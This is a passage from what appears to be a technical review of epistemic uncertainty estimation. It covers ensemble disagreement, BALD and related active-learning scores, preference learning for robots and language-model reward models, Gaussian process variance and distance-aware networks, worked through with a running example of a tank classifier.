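Young proves that successful training can make an ensemble agree when exact posterior samples would not. The theorem concerns networks that train on many small datasets, each generated by its own hidden hypothesis, and learn to predict the answer to a query from a dataset. In his example, two hypotheses predict 0.9 and 0.1. A hidden coin toss picks one of them for each dataset, and the dataset contains no information about the result, so the prediction with the lowest average loss over many datasets is 1/2.

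The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The network can represent the exact Bayesian prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low average loss.
2. With enough training, a network from any random start comes arbitrarily close to that prediction, with probability approaching 1.
3. The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and is zero when all members predict the same. The usual estimate of mutual information meets this condition.

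The measured disagreement therefore tends to zero for an ensemble of any size, while the true mutual information stays at 0.368 nats. Young checked this ten times with ensembles of eight small networks. As the training budget rose from 10 to 30,000, the average estimate fell from 0.231 nats to 0.00035. The early value came from the random starting weights, so it wasn't informative about the coin either.

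The trained networks' prediction of 1/2 is the correct averaged prediction, and checks of calibration, which compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would find nothing wrong. But it is a mistake to treat the networks as posterior samples. In an exact sample, half the networks would predict 0.9 and half 0.1. Restarting the training varies only the starting weights and other random choices, not the hypothesis about the coin.

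The army's classifier doesn't meet the first assumption. It trains on a single dataset that contains no sunny American tanks, so the loss is the same whatever the network predicts for them. Young has a second theorem for cases like this, which covers linear models with more weights than training examples and labels without noise. Each weight starts at a random value with mean 0 and variance α², and training follows the slope of the squared error in infinitely small steps. These steps change the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. The rest of the starting values survive, and the variance of the trained models' outputs at a new input x is

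α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x perpendicular to every training input. If the prior gives each weight a variance of τ², the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². For the sunny American tank, ‖Px‖² is 2. With τ = 1, the correct variance is 2, but starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 give 0.02, and a standard deviation of 10 gives 200.

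In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 models, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%. The ensemble matched the exact posterior only where α equaled τ.

In linear models, an ensemble's variance is wrong by the same factor for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs in the same order as the exact posterior, at least when the prior treats all weights alike. Young's conclusion that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong for these models if the goal is to choose which input to ask about. A rule such as "ask whenever the variance exceeds 1" would still fail, because the scale of the starting weights would determine how often the learner asks.

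Ordinary deep ensembles fit neither theorem exactly, because their members are nonlinear and training usually stops before it fully converges. Young places them between the two cases, but the theorems don't determine where. Weight decay can move them towards collapse, as it does in the tank network.

### A frequentist defence of ensembles

Jain and Bates defend ensembles without assuming that their members are posterior samples. They start from the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly gives each training example a new random weight and retrains the model. The retrained models replace posterior samples in the formula for mutual information. The ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian value tends to 1 as the data grow, if the model is correct and the data identify its parameters.

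With neural networks, this estimate has two parts. The *data part* comes from reweighting the examples, and the *seed part* from random choices during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. An ordinary ensemble keeps the data fixed, so it can capture only the seed part.

To compare the data part with the seed part, Jain and Bates trained an ordinary ensemble for each of four tasks, and one more ensemble on each of several reweighted versions of the data. Each ensemble had ten members, except on ImageNet, where they had the resources for only four. The first two columns of numbers are slopes of fitted lines, so 0.21 means the data part was about a fifth of the seed part. The last column measures how closely the ensemble's ranking of test inputs matched the ranking by seed part, with 1 for identical rankings.

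| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate relative to seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger in every task, and estimates from ordinary ensembles came close to it. Together, the slopes suggest that ensembles captured between half and four fifths of the whole bootstrap estimate. Jain and Bates cite a regression study by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) with similar findings. They also tried to approximate the bootstrap from a single trained digit classifier by calculating how each reweighting would shift its parameters. The resulting estimates were about a tenth of those from Monte Carlo dropout, probably because differences between training runs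 can't be measured from a single network.

The proof assumes that training finds the best-fitting parameters for each reweighted dataset, which it does not do in these experiments. If it did, and only one setting fitted best, the seed would make no difference and an ordinary ensemble would show no disagreement, as in Young's first theorem. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the disagreement caused by the seed, which is all that an ordinary ensemble captures, to be the right size. Jain and Bates acknowledge that a correct model and identifiable parameters are doubtful assumptions for deep networks.

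Disagreement that comes from varying the data can't help with the army's photographs. Reweighting them never adds a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and both rules still fit every reweighted version perfectly. An ensemble will flag such a tank only if different random starts lead its members to different rules.

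## Using disagreement to choose which labels to request

Disagreement about the sunny American tank is useful only if someone then supplies the label. An active learner starts with a few labelled examples and a *pool* of unlabelled inputs, and a person labels any input in the pool on request. With mutual information as the score, the method is Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD):

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
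2. Draw N posterior samples, for instance with Monte Carlo dropout.
3. Estimate the mutual information for every input in the pool.
4. Request the label of the input with the highest value and move that input to the training set.
5. Retrain, and return to step 2 until the labelling budget runs out.

A simpler method would request the label with the highest predictive entropy. Suppose the pool holds 100 photographs so blurred that their labels are random, and one clear photograph of an American tank in sunshine. Every hypothesis gives each blurred photograph a 0.5 probability of being labelled "Soviet", so its predictive entropy is 0.693 nats and its mutual information is 0. For the clear photograph, suppose the shape rule has a posterior probability of 0.6 and the brightness rule 0.4, and each predicts a different label with probability 1. Predictive entropy and mutual information are then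 both 0.673 nats.

The entropy rule requests the labels of all 100 blurred photographs before it requests the tank's. Each possible label for a blurred photograph is equally likely under both hypotheses, so none of those 100 labels changes the posterior. BALD requests the tank's label first. That label rules out one hypothesis, so every remaining BALD score drops to zero.

BALD skips the blurred photographs only because each hypothesis gives them a probability of 0.5. If the training set contains few blurred photographs, posterior samples may still give them different probabilities, as they do for the coin of unknown bias, and BALD will then request labels for some of them.

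### Early results with images

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, used this loop with dropout networks that classify images. On MNIST digits, they started with 20 labelled images and added the ten highest-scoring images each round. The table compares BALD with predictive entropy, random choice and *variation ratios*, which picks the input whose most probable class has the lowest averaged probability. The last column comes from a separate run with a larger validation set.

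| Rule | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error | Error after 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios | 120 | 295 | 1.64% |
| BALD | 145 | 335 | 1.80% |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 | 1.74% |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 | 4.66% |

All three rules needed less than half as many labels as random choice to reach 5% error, but BALD had no clear advantage over the two that don't measure disagreement. Few MNIST digits have nearly random labels, so BALD probably had little noise to avoid. More surprisingly, a rule based on the standard deviation of the class probabilities across samples, which also measures disagreement, needed 695 labels to reach the same error.

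Gal and colleagues tested BALD on 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. BALD improved the classifier faster than random choice and selected more of the malignant images. After four rounds of 100 labels, the classifier did better than one trained on the entire pool, and they suggest this was because BALD avoided images with noisy labels. The evidence for this is thin, because the two test sets had only 200 images each and produced widely different scores.

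*A Study of Acquisition Functions for Medical Imaging Deep Active Learning* (Dossou, 2024) repeated the skin-lesion experiment with a small network and also found BALD slightly ahead of the other uncertainty scores on average. However, the network's accuracy of about 80% is roughly what a classifier would achieve by calling every lesion benign, and it performed poorly on the malignant images with every score.

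### Requesting several labels at once

Retraining after every label is slow. Each skin-lesion experiment took 20 hours even with 100 labels per round. Labeling the b highest-scoring inputs together reduces retraining but can waste labels, because near-duplicates of a high-scoring input also have high scores, and one label may resolve the disagreement about all of them.

Suppose the pool contains two almost identical photographs of American tanks in sunshine. Two equally likely hypotheses give "Soviet" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for both, so each photograph scores 0.368 nats. A third photograph, of a tank in snow, involves an unrelated uncertainty and scores 0.2. Labeling one sunny photograph would reduce the other's score to 0.146, below that of the snow photograph. BALD would account for this if it requested one label per round and retrained in between, but if it requests two per round,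 it selects both sunny photographs.

BatchBALD, the method that Kirsch and colleagues proposed in 2019, scores the whole batch by the information that its labels jointly give about the parameters:

I(y₁, …, y_b; θ | D) = H[y₁, …, y_b] − Σ E[H[yᵢ | θ]]

The first term is the joint entropy of the labels, which is lower when the labels are correlated. In the example, the two sunny photographs have a joint score of 0.514 nats, although their separate scores add up to 0.736. A sunny photograph and the snow photograph have a joint score of 0.568, so BatchBALD chooses that pair.

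Checking every possible batch would take too long, so BatchBALD starts with the best single input and repeatedly adds whichever input raises the joint score most. Each addition raises the score less as the batch grows, a property called *submodularity*. This property guarantees that the greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible joint score.

Computing the joint entropy takes the most computation, because ten images with ten possible classes have 10¹⁰ combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues computed the entropy exactly for about the first four images in a batch and after that estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations. They also had to apply the same dropout masks to every image, because otherwise they couldn't have measured which predictions vary together.

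Kirsch and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates by adding two slightly noisy copies of every MNIST training image. With ten labels per round, BALD did worse than random choice, while the copies did not hurt BatchBALD's performance. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. Gal and colleagues had needed 335 with BALD, using a different network and training procedure, so those changes saved more labels (85) than switching to BatchBALD did (50). On a harder dataset with 47 classes of letters and digits, BALD did no better than random choice, and BatchBALD did better than both.

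BatchBALD removes duplicate questions, but not unimportant ones that are distinct from each other. A batch with one photograph at each possible brightness threshold could get a high joint score without including a sunny American tank.

### Information about the predictions that matter

BALD selects labels for the information they give about a model's parameters, but users of a classifier usually care about its predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that data can be very informative about the first and almost uninformative about the predictions that matter. In their example, someone wants to know a smooth curve between 0 and 1 but measures it, with some noise, at 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 10,000. The curve's values at widely separated points are independent. With their settings, each measurement gives about 0.35 nats about the curve as a whole, or 35 nats in total, and almost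 nothing about the part between 0 and 1. As the measurements become more numerous and more widely spaced, the total grows without limit while the information about that part shrinks to zero.

The same thing can happen with an ordinary pool. In a simulated task with two-dimensional inputs, BALD favoured inputs at the far edges of the space. A larger pool contains more of these, so BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, it did much worse than choosing inputs at random.

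Their alternative, *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), starts from a distribution of target inputs x*, the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. It measures how much the label y of a candidate input x is expected to reveal about the label y* of a random target:

EPIG(x) = E[I(y; y* | x, x*)]

where the average is over target inputs. Equivalently, EPIG is the expected drop in the predictive entropy at a random target. To estimate it, one draws some target inputs and computes, from the posterior samples, how the predictions for the candidate and each target vary together. With M targets and K posterior samples, the cost is proportional to M × K, compared with K for BALD.

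EPIG can avoid requesting labels that mostly reveal a brightness threshold. In the earlier example with an uncertain threshold, BALD ranked a Soviet tank at dusk (0.688 nats) above a sunny American tank (0.325). If the target inputs are sunny American tanks, the dusk tank's EPIG is only 0.064 nats, because its label mostly reveals the threshold, which makes no difference to those targets. The sunny American tank still scores 0.325, so it ranks first. Treating the threshold as a nuisance parameter gave the same two values, but EPIG needs only unlabelled examples of the target inputs.

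Someone still has to supply those examples. If all the targets come from the two kinds of photograph in the army's collection, the hypotheses already agree about every target, so EPIG is zero for every candidate. If half the targets are dusk pictures and half are sunny pictures of American tanks, the dusk picture again scores higher, 0.376 to 0.195.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared EPIG with BALD on three standard classification datasets, using both random forests and neural networks, and EPIG did at least as well. Among the three versions of MNIST they also tried, EPIG's advantage was largest on the one where the task was to distinguish 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits, so most of the available labels were irrelevant. EPIG did about as well on all three versions when its target inputs came from the pool, but this works only if the pool contains the inputs that matter.

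### The value of one more label

Young derives an exact formula for how much an observation reduces the mutual information at a particular input. Let J be the hidden hypothesis, Y* the label to predict and Z the new observation. All the quantities below are conditional on the existing data. The information that Y* and Z together give about J is the same whichever comes first:

I(J; Y*) + I(J; Z | Y*) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y* | Z)

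Moving terms across gives

I(J; Y*) − I(J; Y* | Z) = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y*)

The left side is the expected drop in mutual information at the target. The right side is the information Z provides about the hypothesis, minus the information it would still provide to someone who already knew the target's label. Young calls the subtracted term redundancy given the target. In the dusk example, Z provides 0.688 nats about the hypothesis, and would still provide 0.624 nats to someone who knew the label of a sunny American tank. The difference, 0.064 nats, is the dusk picture's EPIG score.

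The result agrees with EPIG because, if J fixes the probability of every label independently, as a full set of network weights does, the right side equals I(Y*; Z), which is EPIG for a single target input.

The identity also shows why more data of the old kind can't settle the two-hypothesis example. Both hypotheses make the same prediction for another Soviet tank in sunshine, so its label gives no information about J and the first term on the right is zero. The subtracted term can't be negative, so the observation can't reduce the mutual information at the sunny American tank. If the whole pool consists of such photographs, no method of choosing among them will help, and someone has to photograph a tank in different weather.

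For some models the first term is zero and the subtracted term is positive, so the observation *raises* the mutual information. In an example from Young, J and Y* are independent coin tosses, so their mutual information is zero. A sensor then reports only whether they match. After the report, each value of J implies a definite value of Y*, and the mutual information is 0.693 nats.

The predictive entropy of Y* is 0.693 nats both before and after the sensor's report, so the report does not make the prediction worse. It only moves uncertainty from the expected entropy to the mutual information, so Young's description of such data as harmful is misleading. On average, no observation can increase predictive entropy. Active learning meant to improve predictions should therefore reduce predictive entropy at the target, as EPIG does, even in models where that differs from reducing mutual information.

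### Asking people what they prefer

Some labels are judgements about which of two things a person prefers. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot shows a person two possible movements and the person picks the better one. The robot's program assumes that the person scores each movement by a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and keeps a posterior over the weights ω. Each answer updates this posterior. The assumed probability of choosing movement A over movement B is

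exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the weighted sum. People therefore choose reliably when the scores are far apart and almost at random when they are close.

Volume removal, an established method, picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. In practice, its score depends only on how evenly the averaged prediction splits between the answers. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question comparing two identical movements gets the highest possible score, because the predicted answer is exactly 50/50, even though the answer would be uninformative. Questions about nearly identical movements have a similar problem. For example, a robot that is unsure how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better, when hardly anyone could tell the difference.

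They replaced this score with the mutual information between the person's answer and the weights. This is the robot's uncertainty about the answer (the predictive entropy) minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's preferences (the expected entropy). When the two movements are identical, both entropies are 0.693 nats, so the question scores zero. If half the posterior makes the person 95% likely to prefer the fast movement and the other half makes them 95% likely to prefer the slow one, the score is 0.495 nats. Subtracting the expected entropy makes the robot skip questions that people can't answer, just as it makes BALD skip blurred photographs.

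The score also gives a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty in the same units as the information, the robot should stop when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that continuing after that point can't produce an expected net gain, because later answers tend to repeat information from earlier ones.

In simulations of four tasks, choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. The researchers then asked 15 people about simulated driving and throwing, and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, and people rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. These results depend on the assumed model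 of how people choose. The study with people compared mutual information only with volume removal, not with random questions. With simulated users, mutual-information questions produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

#### Preferences about text

Developers of language models collect similar judgements about pairs of answers to a prompt, often to train a *reward model* that predicts which answer people will prefer. Human labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of pairs, so a score for avoiding pairs with random labels ought to help. In an early attempt, Gleave and Irving used BALD with an ensemble of fully retrained language models and found no benefit over choosing pairs at random.

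Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, attribute the problem to poor uncertainty estimates and redundant batches. Their method trains an ensemble of small networks on features from one frozen language model, so posterior samples take much less computation. It scores prompts by BALD plus a term that favours sparsely covered regions of the feature space. On two datasets of human judgements about summaries, the method needed 33% and 68% fewer labels than random choice to learn the preferences equally well. The added term favours novel prompts whether or not the posterior samples disagree, so these savings don't come from mutual information alone. The small networks also can't disagree about a distinction that the shared features leave out.

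Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The language model kept generating new pairs of answers, and AI judges supplied the labels. The active method chose prompts with high predictive entropy, then chose the pairs for which the model implied the largest difference in quality. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long.

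Active selection did help in one fragile setting, when a 2-billion-parameter model was trained to be harmless. Some runs with random selection badly damaged the model's general abilities. With one of the judges, its average benchmark score fell by 9.6 points under random selection but hardly changed under active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection is usually good enough because pretrained models need little steering and their own answers already make informative pairs.

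This experiment doesn't test BALD. A prompt with many equally good answers has high predictive entropy even if people's preferences are fully known. Choosing the pair with the largest implied difference also tends to favour questions whose answers the model already predicts confidently.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), by contrast, propose two methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that use uncertainty estimates to find pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and report matching "static baselines" with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that classical criteria for designing experiments don't suit preference learning. One such criterion is D-optimality, which in linear models with normally distributed noise amounts to seeking information about the parameters, as BALD does. Their two replacements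 needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

These favourable results, like those of Melo and colleagues, come from researchers testing their own methods. Oh and colleagues had no new method to promote, but they didn't test mutual information, so no one has yet independently checked whether it beats random choice on language-model preferences.

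## What Gaussian process variance measures

Researchers can only approximate the posterior of a large neural network, but a short formula gives the exact posterior for some simpler models. The best known of these is the *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its variance is a popular measure of epistemic uncertainty, and several methods try to reproduce it in neural networks. With the most common settings, however, the variance measures novelty much more than ambiguity.

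A *kernel*, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Suppose each training label is the function's value plus normal noise of variance σ². If the prior mean is zero, the function's value at a new input x has a normal posterior with

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here k without arguments is the vector of covariances between x and the training inputs, K is the matrix of covariances among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the vector of training labels. The first term of the variance, k(x, x), is its prior value, and the second term is the reduction due to the training data.

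The labels y appear only in the mean. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026) point out in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* that, with a fixed kernel, any rule for choosing inputs by their variance depends only on the kernel and the positions of the training inputs. If the army had labelled its photographs by tossing a coin, every variance would be the same. The mutual information would also be the same, since for normal noise it is ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²), where s² is the variance above. A learner that ranks inputs by either score could therefore choose all its inputs before seeing any labels.

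Bånkestad and colleagues looked at which points a learner queries first when the inputs lie in a square. An input in the middle can have training points all around it, but an input near the edge has them on one side only, so the variance tends to be highest at the corners. Over 10,000 random training sets, the variance rule mostly selected corners. Expected predictive information gain, with targets spread over the whole square, selected points on a frame well inside the edge. Neither pattern depends on the function the learner is trying to find.

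### One example, two kernels

The coordinates are again brightness and shape, with one training photograph at (1, 1), one at (−1, −1) and the sunny American tank at (1, −1). A second new picture, at (3, 3), is far brighter than either training photograph and has an exaggerated Soviet shape. It is novel but not ambiguous, since the brightness rule and the shape rule both give "Soviet".

The most widely used kernel is the *squared exponential*, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), which depends only on the distance between two inputs. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. With ℓ = 1 and no noise, the sunny American tank has a covariance of 0.135 with each training photograph, and the two photographs have a covariance of 0.018 with each other. Together, the photographs reduce the tank's variance by 2 × 0.135² / 1.018 = 0.036, to 0.96. The picture at (3, 3) has a covariance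 of only 0.018 with the nearer photograph, so its variance stays at 1.00.

The tank network corresponds to a Gaussian process with the linear kernel x · x′ when each weight has a prior variance of 1. The output for the sunny American tank has zero covariance with the outputs for both photographs, so its variance stays at 2. The output at (3, 3) is 3(w₁ + w₂), and noise-free observations of the photographs' outputs determine w₁ + w₂ exactly, so its variance is 0.

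| Kernel | Sunny American tank, before and after training | Picture at (3, 3), before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 1 | 1 → 0.96 | 1 → 1.00 |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 2 | 1 → 0.46 | 1 → 0.85 |
| Linear | 2 → 2 | 18 → 0 |

With the squared exponential kernel, variance increases with distance from the training data, and the unambiguous picture gets the higher value. A longer length scale widens the gap. With the linear kernel, variance measures how much of the input lies in the direction that the training data leave undetermined, as does Young's formula for linear models. Noise makes the linear result less clear when data are scarce. With a noise variance of 1, the variance at (3, 3) is 18/(1 + 2N) after N photographs, and it drops below 2 only with the fifth.

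### How labels can affect the variance

People usually choose the kernel's settings to make the training labels as probable as possible, so the labels affect the variance indirectly. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that its selection rule depends on labels only through refitted kernel settings and noise estimates.

Learning the kernel can make the tank problem worse. If the squared exponential kernel has separate length scales for brightness and shape, the fit depends only on the sum of 1/ℓ² for each, because any two training photographs differ as much in brightness as in shape. Two length scales of 1 therefore fit as well as 0.71 for brightness and infinity for shape. With the second pair, shape has no effect on the kernel, so the sunny American tank is indistinguishable from the Soviet tank in the training set and has a variance of 0.

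A fuller Bayesian treatment averages over kernels. Suppose the learner gives half the probability to the kernel that ignores shape and half to its mirror image, which ignores brightness, with "Soviet" coded as +1 and "American" as −1. For the sunny American tank, one kernel predicts +1 and the other −1, each with a variance of 0. For the picture at (3, 3), both predict 0.02 with a variance of 1.00. The total variance is about 1 for both pictures, but it comes entirely from disagreement between the kernels for the tank and entirely from the variance within each kernel for the picture at (3, 3). Splitting the variance this way separates ambiguity from novelty, provided the learner considers both kernels.

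Young simulated uncertainty about the kernel, using two kernels that agree on the region containing the training inputs and differ outside it. The mutual information between a label outside that region and the choice of kernel rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145 with 32. The examples gave no evidence about which kernel was right, but they gave both kernels more data to extrapolate from, and the kernels extrapolated differently. When the kernels also differed on the training region, the examples did provide evidence about which was right, and the mutual information fell.

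Labels also matter in classification, where the probability of one class is typically 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), with f the function's value. The posterior is then no longer normal, and the variance formula is not exact. Mutual information depends on the mean of f as well as its variance. If f is 0 ± 1, the probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, but if f is 6 ± 1, it stays above 0.99, so the same variance produces far less disagreement about the label.

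### Very wide networks

A Bayesian neural network turns into a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. With one hidden layer, the output is a bias plus a sum over H hidden units, each contributing its activation times an output weight. If the weights are independent in the prior and each output weight has variance σ_w²/H, the central limit theorem makes the sum normal as H grows, jointly for any finite set of inputs. The kernel is

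k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(a(x)) h(a(x′))]

where h is the activation function, a(x) is the random input to a hidden unit and σ_b² is the variance of the bias. Neal showed this in 1996, and later researchers extended it to deeper networks by applying the formula layer by layer. The activation function therefore helps to determine what the variance measures.

Many researchers expect this variance to be high away from the data. For instance, Gal and Smith (2018) write in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that functions sampled from a Bayesian network all fit the training data but take different, rather arbitrary values elsewhere, so their disagreement shows whether an input is near the data.

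In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that nothing in the Bayesian method guarantees that uncertainty grows away from the training data. Suppose there are only two hypotheses and they differ at every input. Labels from one small region are enough to show which is right, and then no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from that region.

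The squared exponential kernel detects unfamiliar inputs because its prior variance is the same everywhere and each training point lowers the variance only nearby. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training inputs cover the area. The kernel of a wide ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance grows with the size of the input, and its covariances don't depend on distance alone. In the tank example, with σ_w² and σ_b² both 1 and no noise, conditioning this kernel's Gaussian process on the training data lowers the variance from 2 to 0.44 for the sunny American tank and from 6 to 0.99 for the picture at (3, 3).

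D'Angelo and Henning trained models on points from two rings, one inside the other. With the squared exponential kernel, but not the ReLU kernel, uncertainty rose in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved much like the infinite-width ones, so the result wasn't an artefact of infinite width. A wide ReLU network can still be more uncertain in some gaps, such as the one between the two clusters in Foong and colleagues' data.

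They also see a conflict between predicting well and being uncertain about everything unfamiliar. On points from a sine wave, a kernel that assumes a repeating pattern had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the squared exponential, but it stayed confident far outside the training range. This confidence would be a failure in a novelty detector but not in a measure of ambiguity, because functions that all repeat the same pattern agree far from the data.

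The squared exponential kernel lost its advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart and used the variance to detect the other eight. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher variance than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The squared exponential scored 0.85 to 0.89, depending on its length scale, and the ReLU kernel scored 0.88. Some unfamiliar digits were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test images of the two familiar digits were, so no length scale could fully separate the two groups.

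### Distance-aware networks

One response is to measure the distance between inputs using the features a network computes instead of pixels. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a *distance-aware* model as one whose uncertainty always increases with an input's distance from the training inputs.

The main obstacle is *feature collapse*, in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same features. A network that classifies by brightness can discard shape. The sunny American tank then gets the same features as a sunny Soviet tank, and no score computed from those features can flag it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) identifies a further cause in networks trained together with a Gaussian process on top. The training objective rewards a small determinant of K, which the network can achieve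 by aligning its features.

The usual remedy is to require that, for some constants c₁ and c₂ greater than 0,

c₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ c₂‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the list of features. The left side rules out collapse. *Spectral normalization* limits how far each layer can stretch distances by rescaling its weights according to their largest singular value, which takes care of the right side. For the left side, designers use *residual* layers, which output x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor c below 1, the layer can't shrink any distance to less than 1 − c times its original size. Even so, the network may shrink differences in shape much more than differences in brightness, as long as it stays within the two constants.

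*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) combined spectral normalization with a Gaussian process as the output layer, under the name SNGP. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives its variance as

φ(x)ᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹φ(x)

where φ(x) now holds cosines of random combinations of the network's features and Ψ holds the same quantities for the training inputs. Labels again don't appear, although they shape the features during training. SNGP needs only one pass through one network. However, a fixed number of cosines can understate the variance away from the data, a problem that *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes as "variance starvation".

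Two related methods do not use a Gaussian process. DUQ learns a centre for each class in feature space and uses the distance to the nearest centre as its measure of uncertainty. DDU fits a normal distribution to each class's features and treats low density as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with an ordinary network and a deep ensemble. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, with "near" for those that resemble the training images and "far" for those that don't. The paper reports no ImageNet result for DUQ.

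| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP and DUQ did worse than the ordinary network throughout. DDU did better on CIFAR-10 but much worse on the near ImageNet images. These results don't support the claim in the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that SNGP matches deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

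SNGP did far better in a different kind of test. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, since even perfect epistemic uncertainty might not solve that task. They generated artificial labels for real tables of data from known priors, which let them compute the correct uncertainty. Of the 17 methods they tested, SNGP was one of the two that came closest to it. One of the three kinds of prior was a Gaussian process, which may have favoured SNGP, and the tasks were numerical predictions from tables, not image classification.

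Distance is an unreliable guide to which labels to request. In active learning on CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues found an average accuracy of 82.4% with DUQ, 73.9% with SNGP, and 79.4% with an ordinary network and randomly chosen labels. Part of the difference comes from the networks, since each method trains its own kind. On one tabular dataset, DUQ and SNGP both stayed below 30% while random choice reached 93%, which suggests that the DUQ and SNGP networks had hardly learned the task.

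### Distance as a safeguard

The best argument for distance is that it doesn't depend on having the right rival hypotheses. If every sampled network classifies by brightness, mutual information is zero for a tank in a desert glare, but a distance score still flags the picture. The original SNGP paper argues for distance using a *minimax* problem, in which the learner minimizes its loss under the worst possible label. With two labels, a 50/50 prediction has a logarithmic loss of 0.693 whichever label is true, while a 90/10 prediction has a loss of 2.303 if the less likely label is true. The even prediction is therefore safest far from the data, where the learner has no grounds for trusting any hypothesis. Gal and Smith also include flagging distant inputs as one of their two conditions for a classifier that manipulated inputs can't fool.

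Preventing feature collapse can also improve measures of disagreement. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports an experiment with several output layers on one shared network, trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. Adding spectral normalization and a residual connection raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from the output layers' mutual information from 0.544 to 0.628.

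But a single distance-aware network doesn't represent the disagreement between the brightness and shape rules. According to the 2026 review that praises SNGP, the method misses uncertainty between separate solutions. A brightness network and a shape network are two such solutions. Choosing questions by distance can also waste them. In the example with ℓ = 1, a learner that requests the label of the highest-variance input would choose the picture at (3, 3). Both rules already predict that label, and learning it would leave the variance for the sunny American tank at 0.96.

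## Inputs optimized to look certain

Researchers usually test an uncertainty estimate on inputs drawn from a dataset, which can miss rare errors. Suppose a network's mutual information is far too low for one input in a million. A test on 10,000 random inputs will miss the error 99 times out of 100, but someone who searches all million inputs for a wrong answer with low uncertainty will find it.

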